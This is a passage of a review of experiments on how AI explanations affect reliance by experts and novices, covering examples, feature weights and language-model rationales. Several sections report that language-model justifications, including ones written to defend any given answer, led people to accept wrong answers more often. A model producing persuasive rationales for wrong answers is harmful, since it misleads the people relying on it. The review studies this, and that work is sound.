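
Chen and colleagues used the recordings to study how people decided to reject advice. They found three routes, each starting from intuition, by which they mean any belief or rule of thumb that a person brings to the task.

One reason people override the AI is that they have a strong opinion about the answer. A participant disagreed with the AI about a truck driver, reasoning without the explanation that drivers who haul private goods earn a lot because the job is tough. "So I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction," the participant said.

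People also used their beliefs about the features to find fault with the explanation. Someone shown a bar chart might object that age should count for more than education. People shown examples asked whether the cases were alike. One participant rejected the AI's answer of "teacher" because the biography mentioned the same sort of "sophisticated" art venues as the two examples, which both described professors.

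The remaining route is to notice that the AI is unreliable on this kind of case. Examples made this easy, because people could see when the AI had misjudged a similar person. With features, the closest sign was a set of weights that almost cancelled out, which participants rarely noticed.

Features also seem to have interfered with people's own judgment. One participant complained that the coloured words made them "think less", and another scanned the colours instead of reading the biography. Participants gave up a right answer for wrong advice 18 times when they were shown features. In eight cases they said they were unsure and deferred to the AI, in six they found the explanation convincing, and in four they disagreed with the explanation but still followed the advice.

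What people say while deciding may not be what causes their decision. But the counts support the idea that visible errors mattered a great deal. The next table covers only wrong advice with examples:

| The AI's record on the two examples | Cases | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 23 | 20 (87%) |
| Wrong on one | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Right on both | 33 | 9 (27%) |

When the AI had misjudged both examples, people nearly always overruled it. In the other 55 cases they were right 25% of the time, hardly better than the 20.5% with feature-based explanations. In this experiment, two misjudged examples always meant that the AI's advice was wrong.

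The benefit may therefore have come less from reasoning about similar cases than from seeing the AI's record on them. A loan officer who learns that the model predicted default for the two most similar applicants, and that both repaid, has good reason to doubt its current prediction. A bar chart with a line of text stating the same record might work just as well, but the experiment didn't test this.

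### Whether the least accurate participants gained most

Chen and colleagues argue that people who know little about a task can use only the third route, because the other two require knowledge of the subject. Examples should therefore especially help these people, which would match the novices' half of the Quizbowl crossover. As evidence, the researchers report that the five participants with the lowest unaided accuracy scored 43.8% alone and 52.5% with examples.

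However, the overall totals imply that the other 21 participants improved from 64.6% to 75.6%, a gain of 11 points compared with about 9 for the least accurate five. Even those 9 points may overstate how much the explanations helped, because people chosen for a low score tend to do better the next time without any help. The five would also have scored 62.5% by following the AI every time. Chen and colleagues don't report how these five did with features, so we can't tell which form suited them better.

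### Why the bird experiment came out differently

In the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, neither heatmaps nor similar photographs improved on the AI's advice alone. All four groups, including the one without explanations, scored significantly higher than the AI's 58%, so complementary performance did not depend on explanations.

The two experiments differ most in how people responded to advice that contradicted their first answer:

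| | Incomes and biographies, features | Incomes and biographies, examples | Birds, features | Birds, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, accepted right advice | 71% | 62% | 33% | 49% |
| Right at first, resisted wrong advice | 42% | 63% | 84% | 79% |

Examples helped people resist wrong advice about incomes and biographies 21 points more than features did. In the bird experiment, examples did 4 points worse than features. The two gaps differ by about two standard errors, so the difference could be due to chance, but that is not very likely.

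The accuracy results of the two experiments differ less than they seem to. In the bird experiment, people improved on their first answers by 7.3 points with examples and 4.1 with features. The final scores were equal only because the group given examples had started lower. The advantage of examples in improvement was therefore 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 2. In the other experiment, their advantage was 8.7 points, with a standard error of about 4.6. A true advantage of 4 or 5 points would be compatible with both results.

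The contrast is most likely due to what the examples revealed. Casolin and colleagues left the species names and the AI's predictions out of their examples because a heatmap doesn't contain them. Two photographs of similar birds therefore couldn't show that the AI had been wrong about them.

A second part of the bird experiment supports this. Participants saw an explanation and had to guess which species the AI had suggested. When the AI was wrong and both photographs showed the species it had suggested, people with examples guessed its suggestion correctly 33.6 percentage points more often than people with only a heatmap. They could tell from the photographs what the AI had concluded, but not that it was wrong. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that Wang and Yin found no advantage for examples because all the examples in that study were cases the model had judged correctly.

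The timing of participants' first answers probably mattered too. In the bird task, participants answered just before seeing the advice, and even without an explanation they kept 89% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, so explanations had little overreliance to reduce. Chen and colleagues collected first answers in an earlier phase, and many participants didn't realise they were seeing the same cases again.

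The participants also had different reasons to make an effort. Chen and colleagues paid $35 for a session of about 45 minutes, and a researcher listened throughout. The online workers in the bird experiment earned $1.20 plus five cents for each right answer, and many of the students took part for course credit. Comparing a case with two others takes more effort than glancing at coloured words, so people may do it properly only when someone is listening. Of Chen and colleagues' participants, 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning, and they may have understood more easily what errors on similar cases implied.

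No one has tested these reasons separately. Researchers could test the most important one by giving everyone the same examples and randomly choosing who also sees the true answers.

### Loan approvals with four forms of explanation

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan requests, a task like the invented loan application. One group worked alone, one had AI advice without an explanation, and four had advice with examples, features, rules or counterfactuals. The rules listed conditions under which the AI would nearly always make the same prediction. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the advice was right in five of the eight cases.

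Cau and Spano single out counterfactuals for raising accuracy, even though participants found them harder to understand. The researchers had expected features to lead to the highest accuracy, because a bar chart gives a quick overview while three similar applicants add many figures to read, but features had no such advantage.

The example-based explanation showed the three most similar past applicants and the AI's prediction for each, apparently without the correct decision. If so, people could see whether the AI had been consistent but not whether it had been right, and they lacked the signal that was strongest in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Cau and Spano also describe an earlier stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues, in which people relied more on the AI with examples than with features or rules when it was confident but wrong.

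The loan experiment could have missed a moderate difference between examples and features. Each person made eight decisions, so chance alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 17 points. If each group had 48 people, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the true gap would have to be about 10 points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

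Cau and Spano compared people high and low in need for cognition, the personality trait of enjoying effortful thinking, but didn't vary expertise in lending. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. A person can enjoy hard thinking and know nothing about loans, so this result has little bearing on experts.

### Pooling 27 articles

Experiments with a few dozen people per form of explanation can easily disagree by chance, which is a reason to combine them. Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, all on tasks where each decision was either right or wrong.

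People gained 0.52 standard deviations in accuracy from AI advice with an explanation, compared with no help, but only 0.09 from adding an explanation to the advice. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points, these gains are about 6 points and 1 point. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice.

Even the gain of 1 point may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias tended to find larger benefits. Haag rated each study's risk based on problems such as unclear random assignment or dropping participants after the experiment had begun. The estimated benefit of adding an explanation was 0.05 standard deviations in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. These differences were significant (p = 0.02), although only four of the 33 studies had a high risk.

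The confidence intervals show how little Haag's comparison of the forms, which found no significant difference, can settle:

| Form | Gain over AI advice alone (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Features were the only form of explanation with a significant gain of their own, but mainly because researchers have tested them more often, so the estimate is more precise. If the estimates for features and examples are treated as independent, the difference between them could be anything from about 0.25 in favour of features to 0.17 in favour of examples. The counterfactual estimate is also a reason to be cautious about Cau and Spano's positive result.

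Much of this comparison is indirect because many studies tested only one form of explanation. The studies that tested both on the same task had mixed results. According to Haag's summaries, examples did better than features when Nguyen and colleagues asked people to classify animals and objects, and when Humer and colleagues asked them to pick edible mushrooms. Features did better in Wang and Yin's study.

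Haag tested whether the results depended on risk of bias or the form of explanation, but not whether they depended on users' expertise. One article in the set, by Gombolay and colleagues, included both members of the public and people with medical training. The two groups diagnosed neurological disorders in separate studies, with explanations based on features, examples or counterfactuals. In summarizing the article, Haag reports that explanations did not consistently help and that more experience seemed to go with worse decisions, but not whether either group did better with a particular form of explanation.

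### How an average can hide a crossover

If a share p of participants are experts, the average advantage of examples over features is:

(1 − p) × advantage for novices + p × advantage for experts

In the invented experiment with a crossover, examples were 6 points better for novices and 4 points worse for experts. The average then depends on who takes part:

| Share of experts | Average advantage of examples |
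|---|---|
| 10% | +5 points |
| 50% | +1 point |
| 60% | 0 points |
| 90% | −3 points |

An average difference of zero is therefore consistent with a crossover, but it is just as consistent with the two forms working equally well for everyone, so it isn't evidence that experts and novices need different forms.

Most participants in this research are novices, so the average can still rule out some crossovers. Haag's set includes tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and rotten strawberries. If 90% of participants were novices, the crossover in the table would appear as a 5-point average lead for examples. With a standard deviation of 12 points, Haag's estimates put examples between 3 points behind features and 2 points ahead, which is below that lead.

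The pooled results are therefore hard to reconcile with a general version of the Quizbowl result, in which examples would help novices much more than features across most tasks. Examples could still have such an advantage in particular tasks, especially where they contain the answer or reveal the AI's mistakes. The pooled results show very little about experts. If experts make up a tenth of the participants, a 10-point advantage for features among them would move the overall average by only 1 point.

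## Language-model explanations for tutors and question answerers

A bar chart of weights can show only what is in the loan application, and similar cases can come only from the bank's records. A language model, which generates text, can bring in other information. If a loan officer asks why an applicant should be refused, it might write that people in the applicant's trade often lose work in winter, though this is in neither the application nor the records. That claim may be true and new to the officer, or the model may have made it up. In either case, it may not have influenced the model's recommendation.

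The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes plausible, faithful and useful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent, faithful if it reflects the computation behind the output, and useful if it helps people achieve their goals. A rationale can be entirely plausible without being faithful at all. Highlights can also be unfaithful, but they at least consist of parts of the input.

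### Judging praise with GPT-4

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online workers who were not tutors. Participants read what a tutor had said to a student who had just solved a maths problem, and decided whether it was effective praise. Under the study's guidelines, effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort, so "good job" doesn't qualify. Everyone read the guidelines and some examples first. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct answers.

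Each person judged 20 responses in each of five conditions: without AI, with a verdict from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and with that verdict plus written reasoning, highlights or both. The experiment varied both expertise and the form of explanation, though neither the reasoning nor the highlights were example-based. The highlights marked the words that GPT-4 classified as good praise. They resemble a feature-based explanation, but GPT-4 generated them on request, and nobody measured whether those words had affected its verdict.

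The AI was right on 16 of the 20 responses in each condition and wrong on four. In the table, overreliance is the share of those four that people got wrong, and underreliance is the share of the 16 that they got wrong. The first row gives the same error rates for people who had no advice.

| | Tutors: accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Non-tutors: accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
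|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | (51.6%) | (25.1%) | 71.4% | (53.6%) | (22.3%) |
| Verdict only | 70.3% | 66.0% | 20.6% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 13.4% |
| Written reasoning | 72.6% | 75.0% | 15.6% | 74.8% | 79.7% | 11.5% |
| Highlights | 70.7% | 65.4% | 20.2% | 76.2% | 79.2% | 9.9% |
| Both | 72.9% | 71.8% | 16.0% | 76.8% | 83.9% | 8.3% |

AI advice improved accuracy, but neither group matched the 80% that the AI scored alone, so there was no complementary performance. Across the four conditions with AI, tutors rejected correct advice more often than non-tutors (18% vs. 11%) and followed wrong advice less often (70% vs. 80%). Because the advice was usually right, non-tutors benefited from following it more often.

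The overreliance figures overstate the harm done by the AI's advice, because people without AI got more than half of these responses wrong anyway (first row). The AI's mistakes were evidently on hard cases. Its wrong verdicts raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for non-tutors.

Written reasoning raised overreliance by about 6 points and lowered underreliance by about 3, and both effects were significant (p = 0.004). Highlights had no significant effect on either. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, written reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, which was not significant. With an AI that was right half the time, the same changes in reliance would have lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points.

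People spent 6 or 7 seconds on a response, on average, when they saw only the verdict, and between 10 and 13 seconds when they also saw either form of explanation. These averages leave out people with extreme times, and the reported statistics suggest that only 58 of the 95 participants remained.

### Tutors who were no better at the task

The tutors were no more accurate than the non-tutors without AI. Neither group did very well, given that 13 of every 20 responses were effective praise and someone who approved all of them would have scored 65%. So the study compares people with different jobs, but not different levels of skill at this task. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22, compared with 39 for the non-tutors. Tutors may have arrived with their own views about praise and kept to them, while online workers are used to applying whatever guidelines they are given. Chen,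 Li and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise, though their unaided scores would not have justified that confidence.

The researchers tested whether AI help improved one group more than the other. It raised accuracy by about 2 points for tutors and 4 for non-tutors, but the interaction was not significant (p = 0.34). They also compared the two groups separately in each condition, and found that non-tutors were significantly more accurate with highlights but not with written reasoning. These separate comparisons don't establish an interaction between expertise and the form of explanation, which the researchers did not test.

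The reported averages allow a rough version of the missing interaction test. Tutors did 1.9 points better with written reasoning than with highlights, and non-tutors did 1.4 points worse. This apparent crossover could be due to chance, because the interaction is only 3.3 points and the reported standard deviations imply a standard error of about 2.5.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) does report such a test, for investment advice. The experiment varied the style of the AI's advice and how much it used the person's context, and compared people with more and less investment expertise. Less expert people moved further towards the AI's advice (p = 0.034), as the non-tutors seem to have done. But expertise and style did not reliably interact. The analysis was exploratory and had only 36 to 52 experts at each level of style or context, so it could have missed a moderate interaction.

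### Arguments for and against an exam answer

Many language models now write a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Others justify an answer after giving it, and a second model can write the justification. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compares these kinds of rationale in an experiment with 125 high-school graduates. Each participant saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from India's very difficult engineering entrance exam, with AI answers that were right half the time, and judged whether each answer was correct.

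A fifth of the participants saw only the answer. The others also saw the reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but measured familiarity by asking participants before each problem whether they knew the answer, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it.

False trust is the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong. Someone who accepts five answers, two of them wrong, has a false trust of 40%. Someone who accepts answers at random can expect a false trust of 50% in this experiment. Each cell below gives accuracy first, then false trust.

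| | All problems | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% / 47.3% | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% / 41.9% | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% / 43.6% | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| Argument for | 58.3% / 43.9% | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
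| Arguments for and against | 60.4% / 40.9% | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

The researchers favour arguments on both sides, because people who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. The other rationales mostly made people more likely to accept any answer. With the one-sided argument, for example, people accepted 74% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones, compared with 60% and 54% without a rationale. The advantage of two-sided arguments is uncertain. Each condition produced about 200 judgments, so the difference in accuracy between two conditions has a standard error of about 5 points, and the largest difference in the first column is 6.6 points.

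People who could not solve a problem were more accurate with any of the four rationales than with the bare answer. Part of that gain comes from a low baseline, since their accuracy with the bare answer was slightly below chance. People who said they knew the answer were most accurate with no explanation, but only by 0.8 percentage points over the summary. Judging from the percentages, the no-explanation and summary figures seem to be based on roughly 40 and 24 judgments, respectively.

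Averaged over the four rationales, people who could not solve the problem were about 9 points more accurate with a rationale than with the bare answer, while people who knew the answer were about 10 points less accurate. This 19-point interaction would be important if it held up, but the researchers report no significance test for it and no group sizes. The percentages suggest group sizes that would give a standard error of around 10 points, so the result is borderline even if every judgment was independent. It also compares seeing a rationale with seeing none, so it doesn't show which form of rationale suited each group.

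One of the study's problems shows that an argument against an answer may have little substance. The AI correctly gave the value of an integral as π²/4 − 2. The argument against this answer was that the result would have been π²/4 + 2 if one step had come to −1 instead of 1, but that step does come to 1. Someone who can do the integral will see that this is no objection, while someone who can't has an argument on each side and no way to judge between them. Empty objections like this could be why two-sided arguments did poorly among people who knew the answer, although those people should have been the best at dismissing them.

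People were also poor judges of where the reasons came from. When asked whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, they said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided argument and 56.5% for the reasoning trace. The model had generated the trace on its way to the answer, whereas a different model had written the one-sided argument afterwards, after being told to explain why the answer was correct.

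### Claims that people had heard before

Familiarity made much less difference in the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*. The 208 participants, none of them professional fact-checkers, each saw eight claims, along with the AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation. Everyone could open the two source documents behind each verdict before choosing whether to use the verdict or do more research.

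People used correct verdicts 73% of the time and incorrect ones 36% of the time. Neither kind of rationale changed these rates significantly. The next table shows how often people used the verdict, by whether they already knew anything about the claim.

| | Some prior knowledge | No prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 53.5% | 55.7% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 55.3% | 59.2% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 50.8% | 52.6% |

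When the verdict came with reasons, use was 1.8 points higher on familiar claims and 3.5 points higher on unfamiliar ones. The difference between these effects is 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 6, so a moderate interaction in either direction is still possible. Familiarity also had no detectable effect on confidence. The table doesn't show accuracy because it combines right and wrong verdicts.

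Access to the documents may explain why the rationales mattered so little. Of the people without a rationale, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Many people evidently treated the rationale as a substitute for the documents, but they could go back to the documents when it seemed weak, whereas the exam-takers had no such documents to consult.

### Persuasion and checking

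Like the tutor study, several experiments that varied only the form of explanation found that prose increases overreliance more than other forms do. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found more overreliance with written explanations than with highlights, which were easier to take in. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, had 85 doctors and medical students, most of them not radiologists, read chest X-rays with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. Written explanations led to overreliance. Adding a heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful explanation tested.

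*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested help that was closer to the retrieved passages in Quizbowl. Lay people checked facts that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. People who read a language model's justification caught fewer errors than people who read the three most relevant passages from the article. People did about as well with the passages as with the full article, and took less time. The researchers had told the model to justify whatever answer it was given, so it also defended wrong answers, as a chatbot does when it defends its own mistake.

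Prose doesn't always have this effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The experiment again varied the form of support but not participants' expertise.

| | Prediction only | With a language model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right predictions | 62.5% | 89.2% |
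| Answered correctly despite a wrong prediction | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

Explanations from experts raised accuracy to only 55.5%. The language model's advantage may depend on the kind of question. An LSAT question usually contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, so the reader can catch a wrong answer by noticing a flaw in the argument for it. A doctor who reads few X-rays can't check an explanation that way from the image alone.

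*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports the closest test of how a rationale affects people who know more than the AI. In the study, 752 people decided whether to hire each of 40 invented candidates. For the first 20, participants and the AI had the same two ratings of each candidate. For the rest, participants also had a third rating, the most important one, which they knew the AI lacked.

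The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points among people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 among those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0 among those who saw extensive reasoning. Both groups that saw reasoning gained significantly less than the group that saw none. They also kept agreeing with the AI more often, about 81% of the time compared with 77%. Their gains may be smaller partly because they started with higher accuracy, since reasoning helped slightly when people knew no more than the AI. The study varied what people knew and whether they saw reasoning, but the knowledge was a single number that anyone could use. Chen, Gao and Liang point out that real experts might be more confident in what they know, or more impressed by reasoning in their own field's jargon.

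Language models can mislead specialists too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians with a language model that cited medical sources for its answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had the right answer and the model had a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they judged that at least one did. Physicians who were already unsure of their first answer may have been quicker to see support for the other one. The study also did not vary expertise or the form of explanation.

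## Why experts and novices might respond differently

Two experiments have produced crossovers, but in opposite directions. In Quizbowl, examples were the best single aid for novices and highlights were the best for experts. In the second analysis of the bird experiment, examples did more for experts. Knowing why expertise matters would help predict which pattern to expect in a new task. There are at least four plausible accounts:

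| Account | Prediction for examples | Prediction for features |
|---|---|---|
| Room to improve | Novices gain more than experts | Novices gain more than experts |
| Ability to check an explanation | Novices gain if they can see the resemblance for themselves | Mainly experts gain, because judging a weight takes knowledge |
| Expertise reversal | Novices gain, while experts have to read more than they need | Novices gain, and a few highlighted words burden experts less than several cases do |
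| Stored patterns | Experts gain more, because they see which similarities matter | Novices gain more, because experts have already noticed what the highlights mark |

The ideas of expertise reversal and stored patterns come from research on teaching and chess, so applying them to AI explanations is an extrapolation.

### Room to improve

People who are less accurate than the AI usually gain by following it more often, and people who are more accurate usually lose. An explanation that only makes people more willing to follow advice will therefore help novices and harm experts, even if both read it the same way.

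Suppose a novice and an expert each make a yes-or-no decision with help from an AI that is right 80% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to theirs. Without help, the novice is right 55% of the time and the expert 90%. An explanation makes each of them 10 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they disagree with it, whether or not that answer is right.

| | Novice | Expert |
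|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is right | 0.45 × 0.80 = 36% of cases | 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% of cases |
| Only the person is right | 0.55 × 0.20 = 11% of cases | 0.90 × 0.20 = 18% of cases |
| Errors corrected by extra switching | 3.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Right answers lost by extra switching | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Change in accuracy | +2.5 points | −1.0 point |

In general, if the AI's accuracy is q, the person's unaided accuracy is u and the extra switching is s, the change in accuracy is:

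s × [(1 − u)q − u(1 − q)] = s × (q − u)

This result holds whether or not the person's and the AI's errors are independent. Cases that both get right count towards both accuracies, so the share of cases that only the AI gets right always exceeds the share that only the person gets right by q − u.

The same arithmetic can produce a crossover. Suppose examples are more persuasive than features, and increase switching by 10 points instead of 4:

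| | Examples | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2.5 points | +1.0 point |
| Expert | −1.0 point | −0.4 points |

If experts do better with feature-based explanations and novices with example-based ones, the reason may be only that experts find features easier to ignore. In that case, experts would do best with no explanation at all. If every participant in an experiment gets an explanation, researchers can't tell whether this is the reason or whether experts understand features better.

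The clearest support for this account comes from an experiment that included no explanations. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game that supports research on Alzheimer's disease. Players watch clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. They judged 40 clips alone and later 40 with recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The researchers compared players of different skill and varied the kinds of mistakes the AI made.

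| | Low performers (16) | Middle performers (33) | High performers (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 51% | 68% | 88% |
| Accuracy with AI | 67% | 74% | 88% |
| Agreed with right recommendations | 77% | 77% | 91% |
| Agreed with wrong recommendations | 64% | 40% | 20% |

Inkpen and colleagues sorted players by their scores on the same 40 clips that served as the baseline, so luck could have exaggerated the pattern. Scores from an earlier practice round of 20 clips, not used for sorting, provide a check. The low performers scored 53% in practice, so they really were weak. The high performers scored 83% in practice, so the 88% they scored without the AI may have been partly luck, and the AI may have helped them slightly after all.

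Low performers also switched to the AI's answer more readily. Assuming players' unaided accuracy was the same whether the AI was right or wrong, low performers took its advice in about 54% of the cases where it would correct them and 29% of those where it would mislead them. For high performers, the figures were about 22% and 9%. But the benefit of switching depended heavily on a player's starting accuracy. Low performers gained 16 points, whereas a player who started at 88% and switched as readily would have lost about 1.6.

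The most common strategy, which 19 of these players described, was to follow the AI when unsure, whereas the people in the numerical model switch indiscriminately. The kind of mistake the AI made also seemed to matter. Players were better at recognising flowing vessels (75% right) than stalled ones (57%), and one version of the AI rarely missed a stall but often raised false alarms. That version improved middle performers' accuracy from 70% to 80%, while the other two improved it by about 4 points, even though all three had the same overall accuracy. The difference is uncertain because only eight middle performers used that version, but it suggests that people's room to improve depends on which kinds of mistakes they make as well as how many.

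Room to improve can also explain why arrows on X-rays raised other physicians' accuracy more than radiologists'. The advice in that experiment was always right, so following it more often could only help. Based on the reported figures, the other physicians would have been wrong about 19% of the time without arrows, and the radiologists about 9%. Arrows removed roughly 30% of the other physicians' errors and 39% of the radiologists', but the other physicians gained more percentage points because they had more errors to remove.

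### Ability to check an explanation

Besides persuading people, an explanation can help them tell good advice from bad. Suppose the expert in the numerical model can see when an explanation is faulty. The explanation then makes the expert 10 points more likely to switch when the AI is right and 10 points less likely to switch when it is wrong. The expert gains 0.8 points from the first change and 1.8 from the second, or 2.6 in total. The novice, who still follows the AI uncritically, gains 2.5 points.

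Explanations can improve experts' and novices' accuracy by similar amounts for different reasons. Factory workers and online novices had similar gains in accuracy from heatmaps of circuit boards, but that doesn't show that they used the heatmaps in the same way.

To check a feature-based explanation, a person has to know which features should matter. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) collected people's reactions to four kinds of explanation for an AI's bird identifications. One participant said, "Very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet." Someone who didn't know this would have no reason to distrust an explanation that emphasised a bird's feet.

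Examples can be easier to check because people can compare two pictures without knowing what distinguishes the species. They are even easier to check if they show that the AI was wrong about similar cases.

People who can't check an explanation may also pick up its mistakes. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people classified buildings by architectural style with written explanations from an AI. Incorrect explanations reduced their accuracy with the AI and left them worse at the task when they later worked alone.

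The best evidence that experts check explanations comes from the expert birders. When the AI's advice was wrong, they kept more of their right answers if the example photographs didn't match the advice. Room to improve can't explain this difference, because the same people saw both matching and non-matching photographs. But the birds also differed between the two cases, which could have affected the result.

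Most other evidence that experts are better at rejecting wrong advice is less informative, because the experts may be checking the advice rather than the explanation. The high performers in Stall Catchers rejected 80% of wrong recommendations without seeing any explanation. In the ChestAId experiment, radiologists rated right advice as much more useful than wrong advice whichever explanation they had, probably because they could read the X-ray themselves. Non-experts can sometimes check the advice themselves too. Bansal and colleagues found that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were on reviews that most people judged correctly without help, and participants in that task were the most likely to report ignoring the AI.

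### Novice and expert data scientists

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed how skill changes the way people use a feature-based explanation. They gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists the Titanic's passenger records, a model that predicted who had survived, and SHAP plots showing how features such as sex, age and class affected its predictions. Participants explored the data while thinking aloud, then answered ten multiple-choice questions.

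The study gave the same SHAP plots to participants with different levels of data science skill. It didn't vary task expertise, as other experiments have, because participants weren't using AI advice to make a decision.

Novices built their analysis around SHAP. They spent 12.1% of the session on its tutorial, compared with 8.7% for experts. They studied each plot closely and returned to the plots before answering questions, but rarely used other means to check what the plots showed. Women were far more likely than men to survive the Titanic, but one novice remembered an earlier plot as showing the opposite and accepted a prediction because it fitted that memory.

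Experts usually began with their own hypotheses and used SHAP to test them. Many looked closely at one plot, skimmed the others and wrote their own code to check the results. They also distrusted SHAP, partly because they couldn't tell how it calculated its values. Several blamed it for problems with the data or the model, and only two correctly separated these. An expert can therefore be good at noticing a problem but mistaken about its cause.

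Naqvi and colleagues conclude that novices overused SHAP and experts underused it, but the quiz provides no evidence that either habit led to worse answers. Novices scored 80.9% and experts 74.2%, a difference of less than one standard error. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so experts with decades of experience in the field might have differed more from novices.

Novices liked simple bar charts, while experts preferred dense plots and tables that let them compare cases and draw their own conclusions. The experts' preference fits poorly with the idea that skilled people need less guidance, unless they see a dense plot as data to explore rather than as guidance.

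### The expertise reversal effect

Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains the effect through two kinds of memory. Working memory holds what a person is thinking about now and can handle only a few new items at once. Long-term memory stores organised knowledge, called schemas, which lets a person treat many items as one. A novice without the right schema has to proceed by trial and error, which soon fills working memory. Guidance can substitute for the missing knowledge. An expert given the same guidance has to reconcile it with a schema that already works, which uses up attention without adding anything.

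Suppose a bank's software shows loan officers that recent late payments matter more than old ones. A new officer learns something useful. An officer with twenty years of experience already knows this, but still has to read the message and check it against their own view of the applicant.

Chartered College's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment with extracts from Shakespeare's plays. Novices learned better when the extracts came with a line-by-line modern translation and notes, while Shakespeare experts did better with the original text alone. The experts who had the notes reported more mental effort because they couldn't help checking them against their own interpretations.

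"Expertise" has a narrow meaning in this research. Kalyuga defines it as the ability to perform one class of tasks fluently, so even a preschool child could be an expert at certain kinds of paper folding. By that definition, an online worker could become something of an expert during a single long experiment.

There are good reasons to doubt that the effect carries over to AI advice. Teachers normally give correct guidance and want students to manage without it later. An AI's explanation may support a wrong answer, and people usually still have the explanation in front of them when they make the decision. The explanation may also be less redundant for experts than a teacher's notes. An experienced lender knows that late payments matter, but can't know how heavily the model weighted them without being told.

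The evidence from experts also mostly counts against this account. It predicts that the extra information in heatmaps would burden experts, but radiologists and factory workers did better with heatmaps and took no longer. According to the Chartered College article, the reversal isn't always complete, and guidance that helps novices sometimes does experts no harm. But if the account predicts only that experts gain less, it is hard to distinguish from the explanation that experts have less room to improve.

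The exam experiment fits expertise reversal better. Rationales seemed to help people who couldn't solve a problem and to hinder those who knew the answer. Half of the AI's answers were right, so a rationale that only made people accept more of them would move everyone's accuracy towards 50%. This could explain why people who knew the answer did worse, but not why people who couldn't solve the problem improved from 47% to about 56%. Expertise reversal predicts both changes, though the evidence for them is borderline.

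Measuring mental effort would directly test whether explanations burden experts more than novices. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports on 38 people who worked with a software agent. Those who received explanations scored 114 points on average, compared with 125 for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136). The groups didn't differ significantly in mental effort, and the researchers suspect that explanations disrupted people's coordination with the agent instead. With so few people, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of nearly one standard deviation or more. The comparison also doesn't separate experts from novices, so it can't show whether explanations burden one group more.

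### Stored patterns

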